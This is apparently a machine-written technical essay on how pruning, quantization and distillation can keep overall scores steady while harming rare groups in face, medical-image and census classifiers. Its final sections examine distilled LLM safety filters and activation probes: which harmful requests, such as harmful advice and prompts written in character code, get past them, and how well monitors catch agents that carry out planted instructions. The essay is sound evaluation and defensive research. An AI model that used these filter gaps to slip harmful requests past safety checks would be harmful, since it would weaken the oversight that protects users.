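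Training 60 networks to audit one takes a lot of compute. In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) found that the full model was already unsure about most of the listed images, giving them scores between 0.1 and 0.9. Sorting images by the full model's uncertainty recovers much of the list without training more networks. This method would miss an image on which the full model was confident but the compressed model changed its answer.

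### Why pruning costs some groups more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, offer a theory. Let $R(a)$ be the rise in group $a$'s average loss (the penalty that training tries to minimise) when pruning changes the weights by $\Delta$. They show that

$$R(a)\le \lVert g_a\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_a\lVert\Delta\rVert^2+\text{smaller terms}.$$

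Here $g_a$ is the gradient of the group's loss, or how steeply the loss changes as the weights move, and $\lambda_a$ is the largest curvature, or how quickly that slope can steepen. The proof approximates the loss near the trained weights with a slope term and a curvature term, then takes the worst direction for each.

Small groups tend to have large gradients. Training settles where the overall loss is flat, which only requires the groups' gradients to cancel when weighted by size. With two groups, the smaller one's gradient is therefore larger by the ratio of their sizes. If blond men are one group in CelebA (1,387 training images) and everybody else is the other (161,383), the gradient for blond men is 116 times as large.

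For a small change to the weights, the slope terms also cancel across groups, so the average loss can stay the same. If pruning raises the loss of blond men by 0.5 through this term, it lowers everyone else's by about 0.004, and the overall loss on the training data does not change.

Curvature depends on how close the group's scores are to the threshold. Tran and colleagues' bound on it contains the factor $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's score for an image. This factor is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 and about 0.01 at 0.99. Pruning can therefore do more harm to a group about which the full model is unsure, which fits what Iofinova and colleagues found about the listed images.

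Tran and colleagues tested this explanation on UTKFace, a set of over 20,000 face photographs, using a network that predicts ethnicity. White people made up 42% of the data and had small gradients, and their accuracy stayed the same or rose under pruning. Accuracy fell sharply for the group labelled "Others", which made up 7% of the data and had large gradients.

But the formula gives only an upper limit. A large gradient does no harm if pruning moves the weights in a direction that doesn't affect the group. The approximation also holds only for small changes, and gradual pruning with continued training can move the weights a long way. One of the paper's experiments goes against the trend. A small network predicted ethnicity, with people grouped by age. As pruning rose from 30% to 90%, the gap between the best and worst groups shrank from 17.9 points to 13.4, while overall accuracy rose slightly.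 I'd use the theory to decide which groups to check first.

Controlling the damage directly has proved difficult. In *Balancing Act*, Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023) retrain the pruned model under a rule that no group's accuracy may drop more than a small tolerance beyond the drop for the whole dataset. This worked on the training images, but on new images neither their method nor the earlier ones they tried reliably reduced the disparity. A developer who has balanced the groups in training therefore still has to check each group on held-out data.

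### Are the affected images just mislabelled?

If the labels on the disputed images are wrong, an "error" by the compressed model may be a correct answer, and there is much less reason to worry. Hooker and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by having 85 volunteers examine 1,230 images without knowing which were disputed. The volunteers judged the label wrong or inadequate for 20.1% of the disputed images and 8.9% of the others, so about four-fifths of the disputed images had adequate labels. Ambiguity was much more common. About 59% of the disputed images showed several objects, compared with 40% of the others, and 44% required telling very similar classes apart, compared with 9%.

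The objection is stronger for CelebA, which the volunteers did not look at. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, asked two people to label 1,000 CelebA faces independently, and the two disagreed about blond hair on 101. CelebA's own blond labels conflicted in 112 of 5,068 pairs of duplicate photographs. That is only 2.2% of pairs, but for 7% of the photographs labelled "blond" in these pairs, the duplicate was labelled "not blond".

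That is uncomfortably close to the effect at issue, since pruning to 95% raised the share of missed blond women by 7.7 percentage points. Some of the older men wrongly labelled blond may also have had hair on the border between grey and blond. Wrong labels alone can't produce a rise, because the pruned and unpruned models are scored against the same labels. To explain the rise, the pruned models' outputs would have to differ from the labels mainly where the labels are doubtful. That is possible, and settling it would require relabelling the disputed CelebA photographs.

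Pruning can improve a network's performance on new images by making it fit wrong training labels less closely. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) gave random wrong labels to part of CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Full networks memorised the wrong labels almost as well as the right ones. Networks pruned to the best sparsity fitted the wrong labels far less well and, as a result, did better on test images, by 5.2% when 15% of the labels were wrong and by 34.6% when 60% were.

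I still don't think equal scores show that a compressed model is safe. Few other training images support the label on a mislabelled photograph, but the same is true of a correctly labelled photograph of a blond man, so a network that stops predicting the wrong label may well stop predicting the correct one too. The overall score can't distinguish the two cases. Even where the label is doubtful, a disagreement shows that the compressed model treats that person differently, so somebody has to review the list of disagreements.

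### Better pruning, and a ranking metric

Pruning doesn't always cause uneven damage. Iofinova and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment with ResNet-18, mostly using models that predicted all 40 labels at once. They trained for longer and removed the smallest weights across the whole network, whereas Hooker and colleagues had pruned each layer by the same proportion. Average accuracy rose from 90.4% for the full model to 91.3% at 95% sparsity, and they found little added bias up to 90 or 95% sparsity. Models that predicted a single label, such as blond hair, started with more bias, but it stayed roughly constant with pruning.

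Their main measure of bias compares proportions rather than error rates. For blond hair, it is the share of women among the people the model labels blond, minus the share of women among those who really are blond. On the counts from Hooker and colleagues, this is 1.4 percentage points for the full model (94.6% minus 93.2%) and almost exactly zero for the model pruned to 95%. By this measure pruning removed the bias, even though the pruned model made half again as many false positives for men and missed more blond people of both sexes. The bias disappeared because the extra men wrongly labelled blond lowered women's share of the blond labels to almost exactly their true share. So the milder result is good evidence that careful pruning preserves accuracy, but weaker evidence that it preserves each group's error rates.

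Iofinova and colleagues also report that AUROC, averaged over the 40 labels, was 0.805 for the full model, 0.815 at 98% sparsity and 0.810 at 99%, so even extreme pruning did not lower this ranking metric. Over the same range, the bias measure rose and the models gave the rarer answer for each label less and less often. Choosing a new threshold for each label on validation data almost eliminated the bias up to 90% sparsity and reduced it beyond that, which suggests that part of the bias came from a shift in scores that does not affect AUROC.

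## Pruned medical classifiers: rare diseases are lost first

The face-classifier studies tracked accuracy and counted errors by sex and age. Researchers have also pruned chest X-ray classifiers while tracking a ranking metric for each disease, which more directly tests whether rare groups are protected when the ranking score holds steady. In the best-known of these studies, *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) conclude that performance on rare diseases degrades earliest and most. That fairly describes heavy pruning, but much of the evidence comes from models whose overall score had already fallen, so it is a weaker argument against relying on equal scores than it looks.

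### Average precision for each disease

Holste and colleagues used two public X-ray collections, NIH-CXR-LT (112,120 images, 20 labels) and MIMIC-CXR-LT (257,018 images, 19 labels). A patient can have several diseases at once, so the model gives every X-ray a separate score for each label. Some labels are far more common than others. Of the 21,081 X-rays in the NIH test set, 8,015 are labeled "no finding" and 62 show a hernia.

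For each collection, the researchers trained a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, 30 times from different random starting points. They then set the smallest weights across the whole network to zero, raising the share of zeroed weights in steps of five percentage points up to 95%, without retraining. Their overall score is the mean of the average precisions for each label.

This mean gives rare diseases more weight than a score pooled over all patients does. Hernia counts for one twentieth of it, despite appearing in only 0.3% of the test images. But if the model's average precision for hernia fell from 0.30 to zero, the mean would drop by only 0.015, which is within a two-point margin.

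The mean first dropped significantly at 65% sparsity on the NIH images and at 60% on the MIMIC images. With 30 full and 30 pruned models, the test has a good chance of detecting a drop of about 0.7 standard deviations, measured across training runs. The test assumes the two groups are independent, but each pruned model came from one of the full models, so a paired test might have found a drop at a lower sparsity.

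### Before and after the mean falls

For each disease, Holste and colleagues recorded the first sparsity at which average precision had lost 20% of its original value. More common diseases reached that point at higher sparsity. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency in training and this sparsity was 0.61 on the NIH images and 0.93 on the MIMIC images. With only 20 labels, the uncertainty range for the 0.61 figure is roughly 0.2 to 0.8.

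A loss counts against parity only if it happens while the overall score still holds. Once the mean has fallen, the ordinary check has already raised the alarm. Sorting the main findings this way leaves little that bears directly on parity:

| Finding | Sparsity | Had the mean already fallen? |
|---|---|---|
| Rarer diseases lose 20% of their average precision earlier | Different for each disease | Only for diseases that cross the line late |
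| Rarer diseases lose a larger share (correlation 0.75 in both collections) | 95% | Yes |
| Rare diseases appear more often among images on which the models disagree | 90% | Yes |

The correlation for early losses shows that rare diseases decline earlier than common ones, but it would be just as high if every disease crossed the 20% line after the mean had dropped. The relevant cases are diseases that cross that line at or below 60% sparsity on the NIH images, or 55% on the MIMIC images.

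Quantized skin-image classifiers provide a cleaner case, although the overall score is accuracy rather than a ranking score. *FairQuant* (Woergaard and Selvan, 2026) compared accuracy across patients recorded as female, patients recorded as male and patients with no recorded sex. Rounding the weights of one small network, DeiT-Tiny, to 4 bits left its average accuracy on the ISIC 2019 collection almost unchanged (81.3% before, 81.4% after). But the lowest group accuracy fell from 81.0% to 79.1%, and the gap between the best and worst groups widened from 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points.

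That was one of six combinations of network and dataset. In the other five, 4-bit rounding lowered average accuracy by at least 7.5 points, too much to count as parity. At 8 bits, average accuracy fell by at most 0.8 points and the worst group's accuracy by at most 0.5, so for these groups and networks, a small average loss did come with a small loss for the worst-served patients.

### Does pruning single out rare diseases?

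Holste and colleagues used average precision because it covers all thresholds, and choosing one threshold is difficult when a model looks for many diseases at once. They preferred it to AUROC because they held that AUROC becomes inflated when positives are rare. This second argument is popular but doubtful. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers for claims that average precision is better for rare positives, and found that authors often give no source or cite papers that do not make that argument.

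In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) tested the argument by keeping a simulated classifier's score distributions fixed and varying the share of positives between 1% and 50%. AUROC stayed the same, but average precision changed drastically. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the share of positives, which on the NIH test set is 0.38 for "no finding" and 0.003 for hernia.

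This affects how to interpret the correlations with frequency. Suppose the scores follow bell curves of equal width, and pruning lowers AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 for each of two labels, one that applies to 38% of X-rays and another to 0.3%.

| Share of X-rays with the label | Average precision before | Average precision after | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.04 | 56% |

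The rare disease is far past the 20% line and the common label is well short of it, even though the model's ability to separate positives from negatives fell equally for both. A correlation between frequency and relative loss would therefore appear even if pruning lowered every disease's AUROC by the same amount. The correlation may be higher in MIMIC partly because several of its labels apply to more than a quarter of the test images, while only one NIH label does.

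The loss still matters to the people who use the model. In the example, averaged over the levels of recall, about one in 11 X-rays flagged for the rare disease shows it before pruning and about one in 25 afterwards, a drop that a radiologist working through the flagged images would notice. The correlation cannot establish that pruning preserves performance on common diseases by losing it on rare ones. Comparing the change in AUROC for each disease would test that better.

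### The X-rays on which the models disagree

Holste and colleagues also adapted the disagreement method from the face-classifier work to images with several labels. For each NIH test image, they averaged the scores of the 30 full models, did the same for the 30 models at 90% sparsity, and compared how the two averages ranked the 20 labels. The disagreement list was the 5% of images with the lowest rank correlation, about 1,054 images.

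The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times more often on this list than among the other images. For a disease with 62 test images, chance alone would put about three on the list, a ratio of 3 would put eight or nine there, and a ratio of 15 would put about 27. Images with four or more diseases were 3.2 times more common on the list. This evidence does not depend on average precision, so it supports the idea that heavy pruning changes how the model handles rare diseases in particular.

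The rank correlation is an imprecise way to find changes that matter, though. If a disease drops from first to eleventh place and the ten labels below it each move up one, the correlation is 0.92. It is also 0.92 if a disease drops from tenth to last, which would rarely affect the patient. Some images may be on the list because the models differ in how they order labels that both score as unlikely.

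To learn what these images have in common, six radiologists each examined 40 X-rays, half of them from the list.

| Question | On the list | Other images | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully agreed with the labels | 55% | 57.5% | 0.35 |
| Image quality, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.09 |
| Difficulty of diagnosis, from 1 to 5 | 2.5 | 2.05 | 0.25 |

The paper's abstract reports that radiologists found more label noise, lower quality and greater difficulty on the disputed images, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in label agreement is three images out of 120. If the images are independent, the data are compatible with agreement on the disputed images being between 15 points lower and 10 points higher.

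The labels are poor in general, since the radiologists fully accepted only about 56% of them. Bad labels could partly explain a small change in measured average precision for a disease with 62 test images. The study does not settle whether the pruned models fail mainly on images with bad labels.

### Four ways to prune, and what happens to heat maps

Holste and colleagues tested one pruning method on one network design. Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) tested 960 configurations in *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*. These covered two datasets (NIH chest X-rays and ISIC 2019 skin images), two networks (ResNet-50 and the smaller DenseNet-121), four pruning methods and 20 levels of sparsity, with three training runs of each combination.

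The experiments covered magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, random pruning, and two methods that use the gradient of the training loss. SNIP multiplies each weight by its gradient and removes the weights with the smallest products. For example, a weight of 0.05 with a gradient of 10 scores 0.5, while a weight of 0.84 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.084. SNIP would remove the larger of these two weights, while magnitude pruning would remove the smaller. GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the network's ability to continue learning.

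| Method | Training after pruning? | Mean average precision as sparsity rises | Heat maps compared with the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest weights | No | Holds, then collapses suddenly | Almost identical, then collapse |
| SNIP | Yes | Declines most gently | Drift gradually |
| GraSP | Yes | Drops at once, then declines slowly | Change at once, then stay fairly stable |
| Random | No | Collapses at low sparsity | Collapse at low sparsity |

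With some exceptions, rarer classes lost 20% of their average precision at lower sparsity than common ones, and had lost more by 95% sparsity. This pattern appeared under all four pruning methods, in both networks and on both kinds of image. SNIP preserved performance on individual classes best, and improved it for several classes at low to moderate sparsity.

SNIP may have done better mainly because of when it prunes, rather than how it picks weights. SNIP and GraSP removed some weights before the networks were trained on the medical images, so the remaining weights could adapt. The other two methods pruned networks that were already trained, without retraining them. A developer who retrains after magnitude pruning could see much less damage than the table suggests.

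Khalid and colleagues suggest that pruning harms recognition of common diseases less because these appear often in training, so the network learns several redundant ways to recognise them, whereas it has only a few for a rare disease. This is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis. They also measure relative losses in average precision, so the arithmetic that favours common labels applies here too. That arithmetic would produce the same pattern under random pruning, which damages everything. With only eight classes in the skin collection, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant.

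Khalid and colleagues also studied heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score. Doctors use them to check that the score is based on the lung and not on, say, a label in the corner. If pruning damaged the heat maps without lowering average precision, that overall score would not reveal the safety problem.

To measure stability, they took the top 20% of pixels in the full and pruned models' maps, then divided the area shared by both selections by the total area covered by either. Identical maps score 1, and maps that overlap only by chance score about 0.11. To measure faithfulness, they covered the highlighted regions step by step and recorded how far the model's score fell.

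Under magnitude pruning, the heat maps stayed close to the originals at low sparsity and collapsed at high sparsity, much as average precision did. The maps from SNIP and GraSP networks stayed faithful even at high sparsity, although the highlighted regions had moved. A SNIP network is trained separately from the full model, so some of this movement may reflect ordinary differences between training runs. A second, separately trained full model would be a useful baseline.

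Grad-CAM produces these maps by multiplying each of the network's internal feature maps by the gradient of the disease's score. The collapse occurred because, at 95% magnitude pruning, 99% to 100% of these gradients were close to zero, compared with 28% to 66% in the full models. Many features were still active, but multiplying them by near-zero gradients left the Grad-CAM maps weak or diffuse.

Neither heat-map measure varied consistently with disease frequency. That is weak reassurance for the rarest diseases, because the test used 500 images per collection, with diseases in their natural proportions, so the NIH sample would contain one or two hernias. The faithfulness test also left out cases to which the model gave a probability below 1%, including those it had missed most completely.

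### Groups hidden inside a label

Khalid and colleagues recommend evaluating each disease separately, but that is not enough if one label covers patients who differ in ways that matter. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues call this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020). Their main example is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in the NIH chest X-rays. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a drain into the chest. The same label covers untreated cases, which can kill, and treated ones, which pose little danger.

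A radiologist reviewing the errors of an existing, uncompressed model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had not been treated with a chest drain. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the model could score well by recognising it. Its AUROC for collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. At a threshold that wrongly flagged half the X-rays without a collapsed lung, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without.

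The size-weighted average of the two subgroup AUROCs is 0.91, not 0.87, so the three figures probably do not all use the same negatives. The gap between the groups is still large.

Compression could widen such a gap while barely changing the scores that developers normally check. If the AUROC for untreated patients fell from 0.77 to 0.70 and nothing else changed, the AUROC for collapsed lungs would fall by 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014, and the mean AUROC over 20 diseases would fall by 0.0007.

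Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find hidden groups. Doctors can list and label the important groups in advance, although they may overlook some. They can review the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did here. Software can also cluster the images by the features the model computes and compare error rates between clusters. For the collapsed-lung images, clustering produced one high-error cluster in which 17% of patients had drains and one low-error cluster in which 84% did. Clustering failed to separate the relevant groups in a collection of limb X-rays.

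Oakden-Rayner and colleagues argue that regulators should not certify models without careful testing for hidden groups. A later study by Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, suggests that a model can pass such a test. It examined a commercial model trained to recognise 124 findings, including drains. The model's AUROC for simple collapsed lungs, which have not pushed the centre of the chest aside, was 0.981. Among patients without a drain, the AUROC was not lower by more than 0.05, the margin declared for the test.

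That margin is generous for such an accurate model, because a fall from 0.981 to 0.931 would more than triple the share of misordered pairs. The study's lead author also worked for the vendor, though Oakden-Rayner was a co-author. The largest drop was in patients who were not upright, the only subgroup tested that the training labels did not cover. This fits the idea that labelling a group in training helps protect it. A developer could use the same labels to check whether compression had undone the benefit.

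Even when the groups are known and a model ranks patients equally well within each, its error rates can differ between them. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 uncompressed chest X-ray classifiers in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*. Within each of two hospitals, they found no significant difference in AUROC between racial groups for any classifier. Yet false alarm rates at the shared threshold differed significantly for 107 classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and for 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The pruning studies tracked only average precision, so they could not have detected a change in these error rates.

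## Safety filters distilled into small models

A safety filter distilled from a larger one can score about as well as its teacher and still let through harmful requests that the teacher blocks. It can also copy the teacher's mistakes.

### How a student learns its teacher's mistakes

The training penalty usually covers departures from the correct labels as well as from the teacher's scores. If $\alpha$ is the weight on the teacher, the penalty is smallest when the student's score equals

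$$(1-\alpha)\times\text{label}+\alpha\times\text{teacher's score}.$$

Suppose the training data include a rare kind of harmful request, correctly labeled 1, that the teacher scores at 0.2. With $\alpha=0.7$, the student's ideal score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. At a threshold of 0.5, a student that learns this score exactly lets the request through, even though the training label was correct. With $\alpha=0.5$, the ideal score is 0.60, and the student blocks the request.

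Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021) showed in *Teacher's pet* that distillation can lower accuracy on the hardest classes while raising average accuracy. They compared distilled image classifiers with classifiers of the same size trained only on the labels.

| Dataset | Change in average accuracy (points) | Change for the hardest classes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 34-layer teacher, 18-layer student | +0.15 | −3.60 (worst ten) |
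| CIFAR-100, equal class sizes | +1.93 | +3.33 (worst one) |
| CIFAR-100, some classes made rare | +2.17 | −1.46 (worst ten) |
| CIFAR-10, some classes made rare | +1.92 | +4.40 (worst one) |

Lukasik and colleagues trace the losses to classes on which the teacher is confidently wrong. They sorted the classes of the unbalanced CIFAR-100 into ten bins by the teacher's accuracy. In five bins, the teacher on average gave some wrong class a higher probability than the right one, and the student was generally less accurate than the teacher. Rarity alone does not predict the losses, since the hardest class in CIFAR-10 gained accuracy even when some classes were rare.

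Repeating the distillation made this worse. Accuracy on the ten worst classes was 3.0% without distillation, 0.9% after one round, and zero after a second round that used the first student as teacher. Average accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout, so it didn't reveal the decline. The decline affected few images because accuracy on these classes was already very low without distillation.

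One fix is to rely less on the teacher for classes where it performs poorly. Lukasik and colleagues estimate the teacher's reliability for each class on held-out data and set $\alpha$ to zero where the teacher is wrong on average. On the unbalanced CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy on the worst ten classes from 0.9% to 4.2%, and average accuracy from 45.4% to 48.6%.

Wang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Distillation for Worst-class Performance*, instead repeatedly shift training weight towards the classes the student currently handles worst. If three classes start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.2, one update with a step size of 1 changes the weights to 0.21, 0.21 and 0.58. They report students with better worst-class accuracy than their teachers. The losses come from held-out data, which the teacher can easily label, but then the teacher's errors also influence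 which classes get the extra weight. For both methods, someone must name the groups beforehand.

### A racial gap measured on very few people

Distillation can also affect groups of people within a class. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning*, Dey and Kumar (2026) distilled a teacher model with 53 million weights into a student with 8,546. Both predict whether a person in US census data earns more than $50,000, which stands in for approving a loan. On 2,000 test cases, AUROC fell from 0.9175 to 0.9125 and accuracy from 85.0% to 84.5%. The drop in AUROC is smaller than the standard error of the teacher's AUROC, which is about 0.009 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, so most developers would consider the two models' performance equal.

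Dey and Kumar then measured the equalized-odds gap. They found the difference between the highest and lowest group catch rates (here, the share of high earners the model identifies), did the same for false alarm rates, and kept the larger difference. The gap between women and men narrowed from 0.093 to 0.080, while the gap between racial groups widened from 0.431 to 0.490. They conclude that an overall score is not enough to show that a compressed model is suitable for sensitive uses.

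The conclusion is sensible, but the race figures only weakly support it. The audit included any racial group with at least 20 people in the test set. About 24% of people in the data are high earners, so a group of 20 would include around five. If the model missed one more of them, that group's catch rate would fall by 20 points, more than three times the reported widening. If the model catches two of the five, the 95% uncertainty range for the true rate runs from about 5% to 85%. The gap also depends on the most extreme groups, which are often the smallest, so it would be well above zero even if the model treated everybody alike.

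The catch rate for Black people rose from 0.474 to 0.632, which is consistent with an increase of three people, from 9 to 12 of 19 high earners. Even if all the changed decisions went the same way, chance alone would produce such a one-sided result a quarter of the time. The rise also shows that a gap can widen without the worst-off group losing anything.

Dey and Kumar report that catch rates rose in every racial group they audited, but in their main results the overall catch rate fell from 61.2% to 59.5%, or from 293 to 285 of 479 high earners. The audit left out one group, which had fewer than 20 people, too few to plausibly explain the discrepancy. The audit probably covers a different training run from the main results, and each comes from a single random seed.

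Lukasik and colleagues had earlier used the same census data to distil 500 decision trees into one. The student's accuracy, averaged over high and low earners, was 79.3%, compared with 76.2% for a single tree trained on the labels. Accuracy rose for 12 of the 20 groups defined by race, sex and income. It fell by 66.7 points for Native American women with high incomes, but that could be two people out of three. The student labelled more people as high earners overall, which raised accuracy for most groups of high earners and lowered it for some groups of low earners, so part of the pattern is a shift in scores.

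Results on two of Dey and Kumar's other datasets raise a simpler concern about thresholds. On records of speed dates, teacher and student both had an AUROC of 0.8653, but the student found 84 of the 276 matches and the teacher found 95. On a bank's marketing data, accuracy fell only from 90.7% for the teacher to 89.7% for the student, but the student found 86 of the 234 interested customers and the teacher found 119. The 0.029 drop in AUROC on the bank data was some warning of this.

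### Near-equal average precision, lower F1

The same disagreement between metrics appears in safety filters. *HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) describes distilling Llama Guard 3, an open filter with 8 billion weights, into a student with 435 million, which cut peak memory use from 28.8 GB to 3.4 GB. The paper compares the two models on four public datasets, averaging the student's results over three training runs.

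| Dataset | Average precision, teacher | Average precision, student | F1, teacher | F1, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.806 | 0.724 |
| ToxicChat | 0.482 | 0.755 | 0.486 | 0.628 |
| HarmBench | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.855 | 0.833 |
| WildGuardMix | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.685 | 0.758 |

On OpenAI Moderation, the student and teacher have nearly equal average precision, but the student's F1 at the default threshold is 0.082 lower. A second set of results in the same paper lists the teacher's average precision on this dataset as 0.875 and its F1 as 0.788. Those figures would put the student slightly ahead on average precision but still well behind on F1.

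Both results can be true because F1, unlike average precision, depends on the threshold. The filter with an AUROC of 0.95 from the earlier examples shows how large the effect can be. Suppose it receives 300 harmful and 700 harmless requests, and all its log-odds shift by the same amount while its threshold stays fixed.

| Change in log-odds | Harmful requests caught, of 300 | Harmless requests blocked, of 700 | F1 |
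|---|---|---|---|
| None | 226 | 35 | 0.81 |
| Down by 0.45 | 177 | 13 | 0.72 |
| Up by 1.12 | 289 | 210 | 0.72 |

Average precision is about 0.90 in every row. The two shifted filters have the same F1, although one misses two-fifths of the harmful requests and the other blocks almost a third of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues report only F1 and average precision, so a developer cannot tell whether their student mainly misses harmful requests or blocks harmless ones on OpenAI Moderation. If a shift is the main cause of the drop in F1, a new threshold would recover most of it.

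The training method may be one reason for trouble near the threshold. Lee and colleagues rounded the teacher's scores to 0 or 1 and gave them the same weight as the dataset's own labels. When the two disagree on a training request, the student's ideal score is therefore 0.5, the usual threshold.

Giving weight to the labels may also help explain why the student beats its teacher on ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. The WildGuardMix result is less surprising, because the student trained on that dataset's training split. The student did not train on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, so that result is better evidence that a student need not share all its teacher's weaknesses.

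Averaging over datasets hid a bigger loss in a simpler version of the student, which was trained on WildGuardMix without the extra prompts that Lee and colleagues generated. Its average precision across the four datasets had a mean of 0.796, above the teacher's 0.772, but on OpenAI Moderation it scored 0.787 to the teacher's 0.887. A developer who compared only the means would have chosen this student despite its ten-point loss on that dataset.

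Lee and colleagues also tested the final student on prompts outside any fixed test set. They ran an automated search for harmful prompts, guided by a small filter's scores, and then scored the resulting prompts with the teacher. When the student guided the search, its average score was 0.83 and the teacher's was 0.82. When either of two older small classifiers guided it, the classifier's average score was 0.84 and the teacher's was 0.00. This is a demanding test for false positives, because such a search tends to find prompts that the guiding filter wrongly scores as harmful. It does not test how often the student misses harmful prompts, because the search favors prompts that the student scores as harmful.

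Both models did poorly on harmful conversations written in a character code instead of plain text, each with an average precision below 0.5. A short round of extra training on such examples raised the student above 0.9, while the teacher still did poorly. A small filter can thus be easier to fix than its teacher, but someone has to find the weakness first.

### What the teacher already lets through

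Da Cruz Filho and colleagues also used Llama Guard 3 to train filters for ordinary processors, and they report the counts that an F1 score does not show. One student is a small language model that writes its verdict as text. Another is an encoder, a network that processes the request once and outputs a score for each of seven categories of harm. All three filters in the table use a threshold of 0.5.

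| Filter | Weights | Harmful requests caught, of 5,761 | Harmless requests blocked, of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 8 billion | 4,241 (73.6%) | 29 (4.8%) |
| Generative student | 0.5 billion | 4,078 (70.8%) | 23 (3.8%) |
| Encoder student | 66 million | 4,442 (77.1%) | 62 (10.3%) |

The generative student raised six fewer false alarms than its 8-billion-weight teacher on 600 requests, a difference well within chance. Its advantage is clear only over a smaller, 1-billion-weight version of Llama Guard 3, which blocked 11.5% of the requests. The paper nonetheless presents fewer false alarms as the small models' real strength. The generative student's 163 additional misses are more than three standard errors from zero, so that difference is probably real on this benchmark.

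Much of the contrast between the filters may come from how readily they block requests. The encoder catches the most harmful requests in the table because it blocks more requests of every kind. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the teacher's two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.95, as do the generative student's, while the encoder's correspond to about 0.92. On that assumption, with a stricter threshold that blocked only 4.8% of harmless requests, the encoder would catch about 63% of harmful ones, ten points fewer than the teacher.

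These percentages are for the generative student at full precision. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues measured speed on an ordinary processor with a version that stores its weights in 8 bits. That version's main score, the mean F1 over the seven categories, was 0.467 on a balanced set of 1,176 requests, compared with 0.503 at full precision. They attribute the drop to borderline requests that cross the fixed threshold, but they do not report the 8-bit version's catch rate or false alarm rate. A developer who installs the 8-bit version would need to measure both.

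The models did much worse on harmful advice, such as dangerous medical, legal or financial guidance, than on some other categories. On the full benchmark, every model had an F1 of roughly 0.20 for harmful advice and assigned only about 14% of cases to the correct category. The models mostly passed these requests as safe, though they sometimes classified them as illicit acts and still blocked them. On the balanced set, the teacher and the generative student had nearly equal but low F1 scores for harmful advice, at 0.416 and 0.419.

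Models with 4 million and 8 billion weights fail alike on this category. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues attribute this to the category's definition, but the teacher's labels could also explain it. All the students learned from those labels, so if the teacher labeled the category poorly, students of every size would fail on it even if its definition were perfectly clear. Training a student on independent labels, or testing a filter from another family, would distinguish between the two explanations.

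The generative student is also weaker than its teacher on self-harm, the category with the fewest training examples. Its F1 for self-harm on the balanced set was 0.542, compared with the teacher's 0.684. This was the largest drop of any category, although only 100 test requests concern self-harm. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues stopped giving rare categories extra weight in training another small model, its F1 for self-harm fell from 0.573 to 0.196. Its false alarm rate improved from 16.7% to 9.0% because the model flagged less of everything.

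A student that performs as well as its teacher therefore also inherits the teacher's gaps. A perfect copy of this teacher would miss 1,520 of the 5,761 harmful requests, including most of the harmful advice. A test set labelled by the teacher would hide all of those misses, since the teacher would score 100% on it and a good student would score nearly as high. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided this by using test labels from other sources. They also corrected two blind spots they had noticed in the teacher's training labels, one of them concerning personal information, but this kind of correction can't fix gaps that nobody has noticed.

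### Detection when false alarms have to be rare

Developers can also replace a large filter with a probe, a small classifier that reads activations a language model already computes. They have the same reason to ask whether a probe that ranks cases well will also work well at a fixed threshold, even though a probe is not a compressed copy of the filter. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested this by choosing thresholds on one set of harmless cases and applying them to new data. The first two monitors below combine activations with features of the text, and the third uses activations alone.

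| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | False alarm budget | Actual false alarms | Cases detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request involves high stakes | 0.957 | 5% | 0.7% | 64% |
| | | 10% | 2.3% | 74% |
| The model will refuse the request | 0.935 | 5% | 2.4% | 72% |
| | | 10% | 9.1% | 78% |
| An AI agent will carry out planted instructions | 0.803 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| | | 10% | 18.7% | 53% |

The monitor had an AUROC of 0.957 and detected 64% of harmful cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Its false alarm rate was only a fraction of that. A looser threshold detected 74% with 2.3% false alarms, so one that actually produced 5% would detect at least 74%. Part of the shortfall arose because only 69 harmless cases were available for choosing the threshold.

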